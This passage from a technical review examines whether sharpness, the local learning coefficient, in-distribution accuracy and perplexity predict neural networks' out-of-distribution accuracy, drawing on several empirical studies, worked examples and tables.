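The OOD gap consists of the ordinary ID gap, which sharpness predicted fairly well in the older studies, and the accuracy lost when the images are corrupted. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, Nakai and colleagues report that the plain Kendall correlation of sharpness was 0.451 with the ID gap, 0.302 with the whole OOD gap and −0.334 with the loss under corruption. Flatter ResNets thus tended to generalise better to clean images but lose more accuracy on corrupted ones, perhaps because their accuracy on clean images was higher to begin with. Distance from the starting weights, the worst selector in the main analysis, had a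 correlation of 0.592 with the loss under corruption.

The other two architectures did not show this reversal. The correlation between sharpness and the loss under corruption was 0.235 for the simple network and 0.298 for NiN. The ID gap therefore accounts for all of the success of sharpness in the newer study for the ResNet, but not for the other two architectures. For a developer who wants high OOD accuracy, the weak result from Vedantam and colleagues is more relevant, since it concerns OOD error itself.

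## Do flatter solutions hold up better under shift?

The idea that flatness should help under shift comes from picturing the loss as a landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training ends near the bottom of a valley. OOD data give the same weights a different loss, so the landscape changes while the network stays where it is. If the valley keeps its shape and moves slightly, the loss will stay low for a network in a wide, flat valley but rise for one in a narrow valley.

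Suppose a network has a single weight w and a loss of ½h(w − w₀)², where h is the curvature and w₀ is the weight that minimises the loss. If a distribution shift moves w₀ by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises from 0 to 0.005h, which is 0.005 for a flat minimum with h = 1 and 0.5 for a sharp one with h = 100.

The argument assumes that the shift moves both valleys by about the same small distance and leaves their floors at the same height. Many shifts violate this assumption. For example, a network that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them could lie in a very flat valley, but the whole valley floor would rise once the birds appeared on land. Whether flatness helps therefore has to be tested empirically, and the answer depends heavily on how one measures flatness.

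### Definitions of sharpness

The largest study of the question is by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They distinguish worst-case from average-case sharpness. Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, δ a change to the weights, and r a radius that the researcher chooses. Then

worst-case sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

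average-case sharpness = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with each δᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation r.

At a minimum and for a small radius r, average-case and worst-case sharpness depend only on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Average-case sharpness is about r²/2 times the Hessian's trace, which adds up the curvature over all directions. Worst-case sharpness is about r²/2 times its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. If training stops short of a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the slope of the loss instead.

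Adaptive sharpness scales the change to each weight by that weight's size. The average-case version draws each change δᵢ with standard deviation r|wᵢ|, and the worst-case version requires ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ r, where the division is elementwise. In the variant that Andriushchenko and colleagues use most, no weight may change by more than a fraction r of its size.

### The rescaling problem

The adaptive version addresses an objection that Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number doesn't change the network's output, but it can greatly change its sharpness.

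The smallest example has two weights and computes f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose the only training point is x = 1, with a correct output of 1, and the loss is squared error. The weights (1, 1) fit it perfectly. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives (10, 0.1), which produces the same output for every x.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
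| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Loss after raising w₂ by 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| Trace of the adaptive Hessian | 4 | 4 |

Under the ordinary definition, the second network is about 50 times as sharp, and a larger factor could make it arbitrarily sharp. Both networks produce the same output for every input, so they have the same accuracy on any OOD data. Adaptive sharpness solves this problem by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two corresponding weights, which cancels the factors of 10.

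Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Once a classifier makes no training errors, multiplying all its scores by 10 pushes the loss towards zero and lowers adaptive sharpness without changing any decision. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed sharpness after dividing each image's class scores by their standard deviation.

Invariance also doesn't settle which definition of sharpness to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear predictor whose coefficients are each the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, its average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of them. A predictor with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is then flatter on average than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its sum is 1 rather than 2, but it is sharper in the worst case,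 because its largest coefficient is 1 rather than 0.5. A low sum is a good sign if the true rule uses only a few inputs, and a low maximum is a better sign if it uses many. Which definition predicts performance therefore depends on the data, even when the new data are ID.

### Sharpness in larger models

Before 2023, most of the evidence on sharpness came from small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and a language model. Three of their pools consist of transformers that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The first has 56 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch, with ID error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second has networks trained on a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, and then on ImageNet. The third has CLIP, a model trained on a much larger set of captioned images, and 71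 copies of it that other researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.

The table gives Kendall correlations between adaptive sharpness and test error, at the middle of the three radii tested. A positive value means flatter networks tended to make fewer errors. The OOD ranges cover four test sets: artistic renditions, sketches, photographs selected because classifiers mislabel them, and objects in unusual positions.

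| Networks | Worst-case, raw scores | Worst-case, normalised scores | Average-case, normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | ID −0.42; OOD −0.45 to −0.27 | ID 0.08; OOD −0.07 to 0.09 | ID 0.44; OOD 0.29 to 0.43 |
| First trained on ImageNet-21k | ID −0.10; OOD −0.07 to 0.11 | ID −0.48; OOD −0.51 to −0.33 | ID −0.12; OOD −0.14 to −0.08 |
| Fine-tuned from CLIP | ID 0.20; OOD −0.58 to −0.18 | ID 0.04; OOD −0.47 to −0.28 | ID −0.21; OOD −0.27 to −0.02 |

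Flatness clearly helped in only one of the nine combinations, average-case sharpness with normalised scores for the networks trained from scratch. But without the normalisation, the correlation for the same networks was −0.44 on ID data and between −0.47 and −0.28 on OOD data. With the normalisation, average-case sharpness had slightly negative correlations in the other two pools. A developer without OOD labels could not have known which version to trust.

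In the CLIP pool, flatness was associated with worse performance under shift. Networks fine-tuned with a higher learning rate tended to be flatter, but a high learning rate also moves a network further from CLIP's original features, which are more robust to shift because they were learned from a much larger data set. The flattest networks had therefore often lost the most of CLIP's robustness. This loss mattered little on ImageNet itself, where the correlations are close to zero.

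A larger learning rate often improves generalisation when convolutional networks are trained from scratch. Because it also tends to produce flatter solutions, flatness can then appear to predict good generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness correlates more with settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. They found a similar trend when they replaced test error with the generalisation gap, so the choice of target does not explain their negative results.

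Their language experiment removes the learning rate as a factor by using 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with the same settings. The copies were trained on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and differ only in their random seed. They have nearly the same ID accuracy, but their error rates run from 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test set on which superficial cues such as shared words are misleading. A good OOD measure would therefore be very valuable here. At the smallest radius, worst-case sharpness had correlations between −0.24 and −0.07 with error on three parts of HANS. For average-case sharpness, the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.24 depending on the radius, the normalisation and the part of HANS.

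Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the older positive results simply need small data sets and networks trained to a true minimum. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. For the ResNets, worst-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius had a correlation with ID error of 0.30 using normalised scores and −0.36 using raw ones. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the correlations were 0.18 and −0.42. For the transformers, using raw scores, the correlations were −0.68 on ID data and −0.63 on corrupted images.

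Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (altered copies of the images), the ID correlation was strong and positive, but it disappeared when networks with different augmentation were pooled. On the corrupted images, the pattern was unclear even among networks with the same augmentation. Ordinary worst-case sharpness, which is open to the rescaling objection, did about as well on the ResNets as the best adaptive version, with correlations of about 0.30 on ID data and 0.24 on corrupted images. Training may keep the layers of such networks roughly balanced, so the extreme rescalings in the objection rarely occur.

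Andriushchenko and colleagues also did not find a weaker pattern that would still make flatness useful, in which the very flattest networks are reliably good even though some sharp ones are good too. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another definition of sharpness, cites earlier theoretical work showing that some of the flattest models possible do not generalise.

### Sharper networks that do better

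These comparisons mostly involved networks that differed in several settings at once. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) instead changed one part of the training at a time. They compared a plain baseline network with regularised versions, which were trained with a technique intended to improve generalisation. Each comparison used ten random seeds, and for each seed all versions started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order.

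One of the techniques was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is meant to lower the loss at the worst nearby point in weight space. The table shows ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm measures how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow or shrink together. Rescaling the layers does not change it, and a higher value means a sharper solution.

| Training | ID accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm |
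|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.107 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.940 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.571 |

The baseline was the flattest and, apart from a negligible difference from weight decay, the least accurate. The sharpest version performed best on both ID and OOD data. The baseline was also the flattest by two other measures of sharpness. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Augmentation with SAM raised accuracy on corrupted images from 38.8% to 45.4% and the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.294 to 4.179.

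However, the added sharpness did not itself make the networks better. Weight decay doubled the Fisher–Rao norm without improving accuracy. Varying SAM's radius, which controls how far away it searches for a point with high loss, gives the clearest counterexample. At a radius of 0.25, the network was much sharper than the baseline and reached 68.5% accuracy on corrupted images. At 0.5 it was sharper still, but its accuracy on those images fell to 52.8%, below the baseline. At 0.0025 it was slightly flatter than the baseline and slightly more accurate, at 60.1%.

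Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how tightly the learned function has to fit its boundary between classes. They illustrate this with two rings of points, one inside the other. When they moved the rings closer together, small networks still classified every training and test point correctly, but their solutions became sharper. This shows that sharp solutions can generalise well to ID test points, but the experiment did not test them under shift.

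Another possible explanation is that regularised networks look sharper partly because they fit the training data less completely. The baseline ResNets classified all their training images correctly, while those trained with augmentation and SAM classified about 97.7% correctly. A network that fits its training data with near-total confidence has a loss close to zero, and small changes to its weights barely raise it. Networks trained with SAM alone also had about 100% training accuracy, but their loss could still have been higher than the baseline's. Comparing the networks at equal training loss would help to separate the two explanations.

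The OOD result also adds little evidence about sharpness beyond the ID result, because the networks in the table rank in almost the same order by accuracy on corrupted images as by ID accuracy. The study does show that choosing a network for its flatness would have meant choosing a poor one on both kinds of data.

### Combining sharpness with complexity

Sharpness might fail on its own because the PAC-Bayes bounds that motivate it also contain a term for complexity. Cheng and colleagues tested whether sharpness and complexity together explain generalisation better. They measured generalisation as ID test loss minus training loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so none of their results concern OOD data.

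They paired four versions of adaptive sharpness with four measures of complexity, including the size of the weights and a function norm. The function norm measures the size of the scores that a network gives to a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average score. It depends only on these scores, so changing the weights in a way that leaves the scores the same does not affect it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the two quantities together without choosing a formula to combine them. They predicted that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity (measured by the function norm) than another would have the smaller gap, and counted how often this was wrong. For ResNets without batch normalisation (a step that standardises the signals inside a network), sharpness alone put 19.1% of pairs in the wrong order and the function norm alone 16.2%. When the two measures agreed,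 they were wrong in only 1.5% of cases. For VGG13, another network design, with batch normalisation, the error rates were 21.2% for sharpness, 24.1% for the function norm and 2.8% when the two agreed.

These figures exaggerate the gain, because the joint rule makes no prediction when the two measures disagree. Leaving out those pairs would lower the error rate even if the measures' mistakes were independent. Two such measures, wrong for 19.1% and 16.2% of pairs, would both be wrong for 3.1% and both right for 67.8%, so the joint rule would be wrong for 4.4% of the pairs on which they agree. The observed rate is only 1.5%, which suggests that the measures do complement each other, but much of the drop from 16.2% comes from leaving out the hard cases.

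Linear regression uses all the networks and shows a smaller improvement. For the same ResNets, the function norm alone explained 72% of the variance in the gap, and adding sharpness raised this to 85%. Some increase was expected, since adding a variable can't worsen the fit to the same data. For VGG13, the best single measure explained 83% and the best pair 97%. But for WideResNets without batch normalisation, the lowest error rate for any pair of measures was 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% for the best single measure.

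The radius mattered more than whether sharpness was an average or a maximum. For the ResNets without batch normalisation, the trace of the adaptive Hessian, which describes an infinitesimally small neighbourhood, was wrong for 63.4% of pairs. The 19.1% above comes from random changes to each weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. This could explain some of the conflict between older studies that used different radii. But a large radius does not always help, since the correlations in the study by Andriushchenko and colleagues also changed sign with the radius, in no consistent direction.

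Part of the function norm's success may come from using the gap in loss, rather than accuracy, as the target. When a network is wrong by a wide margin, its loss is roughly proportional to that margin, so doubling all its scores nearly doubles the loss on its worst mistakes without adding new ones. Among networks with almost no training loss, larger scores can therefore mean a larger gap in loss even if accuracy is the same. Someone who wants high OOD accuracy would need to test these pairs separately, on shifted data and with accuracy as the target.

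### The local learning coefficient

A newer approach measures the volume of the low-loss region around a solution instead of the steepness of the loss there. V(c) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most c above the minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes the local learning coefficient as the exponent k when V(c) shrinks roughly like cᵏ as c approaches zero. A low coefficient means that the region shrinks slowly. Singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that the idea comes from, treats such a solution as simpler.

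Three losses with a single weight show how this differs from sharpness.

| Loss | Volume V(c) | Coefficient k | Second derivative at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2c^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100w² | 0.2c^(1/2) | 1/2 | 200 |
| w⁴ | 2c^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |

The second valley is a hundred times as sharp as the first but has the same coefficient, k. If c falls by a factor of 10,000, the volume falls by a factor of 100 for the first two valleys and only 10 for the third. If a model has N weights and the loss has curvature in every direction, k is N/2, and it is lower if the loss stays flat in some directions. So k is closer to a count of the directions that affect the loss than to a measure of steepness.

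The coefficient also avoids the rescaling problem. In the two-weight ReLU network, the zero-loss solutions with positive weights form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the loss rises only when the weights leave that curve. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits Lau and colleagues with a general proof that the coefficient stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates.

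The evidence linking flatness to performance concerns ID data. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) describe the earlier evidence for a link with generalisation as purely empirical and add some theory. They prove, for instance, that at most 2k directions have non-zero curvature at a minimum. Their theory assumes that new data are ID.

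Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region of parameter space in which a network's predictions stay nearly the same. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained to fit its training data but do badly on some held-out images. As they had predicted, the second network had a smaller volume, but the held-out images were also in-distribution, so the comparison did not test performance under shift.

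We found no published test of whether the local learning coefficient predicts OOD performance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that existing theory covers only ID generalisation, and lists a predictive theory of OOD generalisation as an open problem. A low coefficient also may not be a good sign under every shift. According to *Patterning* (2026), when solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the simpler one, which has the lower coefficient. If recognising water is simpler than recognising a waterbird, the solution with the lower coefficient could be the one that fails when the background changes.

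## How much does ID accuracy already reveal?

Few measures predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did in the studies by Vedantam and colleagues and by Nakai and colleagues. Other work has found that on many data sets a model's ID accuracy almost determines its OOD accuracy, which leaves little for another measure to predict. But on other data sets, ID accuracy is uninformative or even misleading.

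### The near-linear relation

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. For each pair of ID and OOD test sets, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. In many of these plots, the points, one per model, lay close to a straight line.

Miller and colleagues plotted both accuracies after transforming them with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches differences near 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% takes up about ten times as much of the axis as a rise from 60% to 61%. The points fit a line much better on this scale than on a plain percentage scale.

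The table shows how well a line fitted. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
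| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

These lines lie below the diagonal, so the models lose accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. Bounds like Ben-David's can't predict that amount, because they only limit how far OOD accuracy can be from ID accuracy. When Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data, CIFAR-10 models still moved along the same line, with an R² of 0.99.

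An R² close to 1 over such a varied pool is less helpful for choosing between similar models. If R² is 0.98 over the whole pool, it would be only about 0.33 in a subset whose transformed ID accuracies are a tenth as spread out, with the same scatter around the line.

On some data sets, ID and OOD accuracy had no clear linear relation. Camelyon17 consists of tissue samples from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in samples from a new one. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The relation was also weak (R² = 0.44) when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images.

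Pretraining can also change the line that relates ID to OOD accuracy. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others on iWildCam. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, they were more accurate but stayed on the same line. ID accuracy can therefore mislead when used to compare models with different pretraining, even if it ranks the models within each group well.

### A Gaussian model of the line

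Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs with label y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy is

ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The distribution shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

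Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Miller and colleagues simulated 100,000 dimensions, where this is about 0.003, so the second term almost disappears. With their values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the line maps ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% to OOD accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95%.

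The result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A shift that reverses a spurious feature breaks this assumption, because training has turned the weights towards that feature. The cosine can then be strongly negative, and most negative for the classifiers that rely most on the feature. Pretraining can break the assumption in the opposite direction if the extra data contain information about the shift.

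The model may also explain why Gaussian noise weakened the relation. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Adding equal noise in every direction changes these proportions, so the model no longer predicts a line. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, which preserves the proportions. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence for the explanation in that one case. However, the model assumes linear classifiers and very simple data, and it does not explain Camelyon17.

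### What other measures add to ID accuracy

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested a wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and 36 data sets. The data sets cover ten tasks, such as recognising the same objects in photographs, paintings and sketches. Training on one data set and testing on another from the same task gave 172 ID–OOD pairs.

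Wenzel and colleagues computed six kinds of measure for each network, including classification error, log-likelihood, calibration error and error under adversarial attack (tiny changes to an image designed to make the network fail). They also repeated most of these measurements on ID test images with 17 kinds of artificial corruption.

Of the measures they computed from ID data, plain ID error best predicted OOD error. To find out what the other measures added, for each pair of data sets they fitted a line predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the line's residuals. This serves the same purpose as a partial correlation.

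After this adjustment, the other measures added little information about OOD error. Error on corrupted images had correlated strongly with OOD error, but mostly because networks with low ID error also did well on corrupted images. The same was true of error under adversarial attack. ID calibration did not predict OOD error even before the adjustment. The pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning was one of the more useful additions, perhaps because it reflects the quality of features that a small ID test set does not fully test.

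These results are averages over tasks, so a measure that is useless in general could still be informative in a single task. Calibration had a strong positive correlation with OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, but a strong negative correlation on FMoW. To predict OOD accuracy from calibration, a developer would have to know in advance which kind of task they had. The study also did not include sharpness, weight norms or most of the other measures from theory, so one of those could still add more.

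Labelled data from other OOD sources were much more useful. Where a task had several OOD data sets, Wenzel and colleagues used a network's average performance on the others to predict its performance on the one of interest. This average predicted OOD error better than ID error did, and it still added substantial information after the adjustment. They consider it the most reliable of the model selection methods they tested. It requires more information than ID accuracy does, but a developer who can label data from a second hospital or a second set of cameras may benefit more from doing so than from computing another measure on ID data.

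The study also shows that averaging over data sets can make ID accuracy look more reliable than it is. Here are the average errors for four of the nine architectures.

| Architecture | ID error | OOD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1% | 36.4% | 26.3 points |
| ViT-B | 12.4% | 38.4% | 25.9 points |
| ResNet50 | 12.4% | 40.6% | 28.3 points |
| DenseNet169 | 14.5% | 44.3% | 29.8 points |

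Average ID error puts no pair of the nine architectures in the wrong order, although it doesn't distinguish ViT-B from ResNet50. The difference between OOD and ID error is a worse predictor because it ranks ViT-B above DeiT, which is more accurate.

Individual pairs of data sets were far less orderly. Some showed a clear rising line. In others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line. Sometimes every network did badly on the OOD data, and sometimes the points formed a shapeless cloud. However, Wenzel and colleagues never found a falling line, in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. They concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good strategy.

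### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because of how they chose their models. Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

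For nearly all ten original networks, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. In this larger pool, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell as ID accuracy increased. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a similar moon-shaped pattern in data with spurious correlations.

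Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten original networks together, including only the ordinary classifiers retrained for ten passes. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Using ID accuracy to decide when to stop training could therefore mislead a developer even on a data set where comparing finished models shows no relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

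Inverse patterns between ID and OOD accuracy also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five further data sets, this time with ordinary training methods. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years, the point in training with the highest ID accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues prove for linear regression that a spurious feature is enough to produce the reversal. In a small numerical version, the target y equals a robust feature plus noise with variance 0.5. A predictor that uses only the robust feature has a mean squared error of 0.5 on both ID and OOD data. A second, spurious feature equals y plus noise whose variance is 0.25 on ID data but may be larger on OOD data. The best predictor on ID data gives the spurious feature a weight of 2/3 and the robust one 1/3.

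| Noise variance in the spurious feature | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (ID data) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.83 |

If the noise only doubles, the feature still helps, and the predictor with the lower ID error also has the lower OOD error. Once the variance passes 1, the ranking reverses. For the same two predictors, OOD error can therefore rise or fall with ID error, depending on the size of the shift.

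Results are most extreme when researchers deliberately reverse the spurious feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that discourages features whose relation to the label changes between training sources. It added three kinds of spurious feature to three text data sets and reversed them in the OOD test. In all nine cases, ordinary training had higher ID accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but lower OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Selecting by ID accuracy would therefore have picked the method with worse OOD accuracy every time. Reversing a spurious feature is a harsh test, though, and real shifts will often only weaken its relation to the label.

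Errors in the training labels can also reverse the positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments on handwritten digits whose colour correlates with their label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell. The positive relation persisted on noisy data if training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

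It is unknown how often the relation reverses in practice. Teney and colleagues say this is hard to estimate, partly because many studies discard every model whose ID accuracy is below the maximum. Their results also don't mean that high OOD accuracy always requires lower ID accuracy. The best published methods for Camelyon17, which use additional knowledge about the task, exceed both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in their experiment.

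### Does a benchmark with a line test for spurious features?

On most popular benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. This is unexpected if spurious features matter, because relying on them should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. One explanation is that spurious features do little harm in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that these benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would reveal the harm.

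"Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?" derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. It shows that when these conditions hold, the strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears. A benchmark that shows this correlation therefore fails the conditions. A model that exploits every correlation in the training data can do well on such a benchmark, so a good score isn't evidence that the model ignores spurious features. The paper's audit of leading OOD data sets found that most show the correlation.

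Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays to illustrate how ID accuracy can mislead. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on new X-rays from a hospital with the same practice but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A benchmark would have to include enough of these patients to expose the problem.

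FMoW, which had one of the straightest lines between ID and OOD accuracy in the study by Miller and colleagues, fits the argument. According to *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a benchmark for spurious features, FMoW's test images come from later years but don't reverse the spurious correlations in its training data.

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy also depends on which models researchers compare. In the Camelyon17 experiments, the same test data gave a vertical line for one pool of models and a falling line for another. A benchmark without a line is also not necessarily a good test of spurious features. On CIFAR-10, for example, Gaussian noise weakened the relation for reasons related to covariance. Stanford HAI reports the advice to prioritise benchmarks without the line, which is sensible as a first filter, but researchers still have to check what changes between the training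 and test data.

A benchmark on which ID and OOD accuracy fall along a line can also be the right one for a particular use. A company that will apply its model to next year's satellite images faces roughly the shift in FMoW, where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy very well. "Misspecified" here means only that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features. It can still be useful for predicting OOD accuracy.

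ID and OOD accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on some groups of images within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per data set and used an algorithm to select the OOD examples on which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest correlation. They then tested the selected examples on models not used in the selection.

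On Terra Incognita, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 over all the OOD images but −0.77 on a selection of up to 1,000 of them (about 16%). On chest X-rays, it was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 (about 77%). On PACS, only about 6% of the images could form a group with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

Since the algorithm searched for negative correlations, finding some is not surprising. The separate models make pure chance an unlikely explanation, and random selections of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. But wrong labels in the OOD data could produce the same pattern, because a better model will more often disagree with a wrong label and be marked incorrect. The researchers checked the images that models most often got wrong and found a correlation near zero there. This doesn't fully rule out wrong labels, because when nearly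 all models fail on an image, their results vary too little to show much correlation. The selected groups do have recognisable content, such as animals that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, which supports the spurious-feature explanation.

A negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose that, from the worst model to the best, accuracy falls by 2 points on 77% of the images and rises by 20 points on the rest. The correlation on the larger group could be strongly negative, yet overall accuracy would rise by about 3 points. Even a small decline may matter to a hospital if it affects patients with a particular condition, but it would not make the model with the highest ID accuracy a bad choice overall.

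### Perplexity in language models

Developers often evaluate language models by perplexity instead of accuracy. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model gives the correct text higher probability. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct symbol. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity ranks models correctly under distribution shift.

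They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 digits, and the OOD strings had 128. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 100 steps during the 5,000-step training run, and measured each checkpoint's log-perplexity and F1 score, a measure of correct answers.

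On ID strings, log-perplexity and F1 had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity almost always meant more correct answers. On OOD strings the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity ranked the checkpoints badly on OOD strings even though Veličković and colleagues computed it from the correct OOD answers.

The reason is that perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. If a model gives probability c to its chosen answer on every yes-or-no question and has accuracy a, then

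log-perplexity = −a log(c) − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

Two invented models show how a shift can reverse the ranking even if their confidence stays the same.

| | Model A, confidence 99% | Model B, confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| ID log-perplexity | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| OOD accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| OOD log-perplexity | 1.39 | 0.75 |

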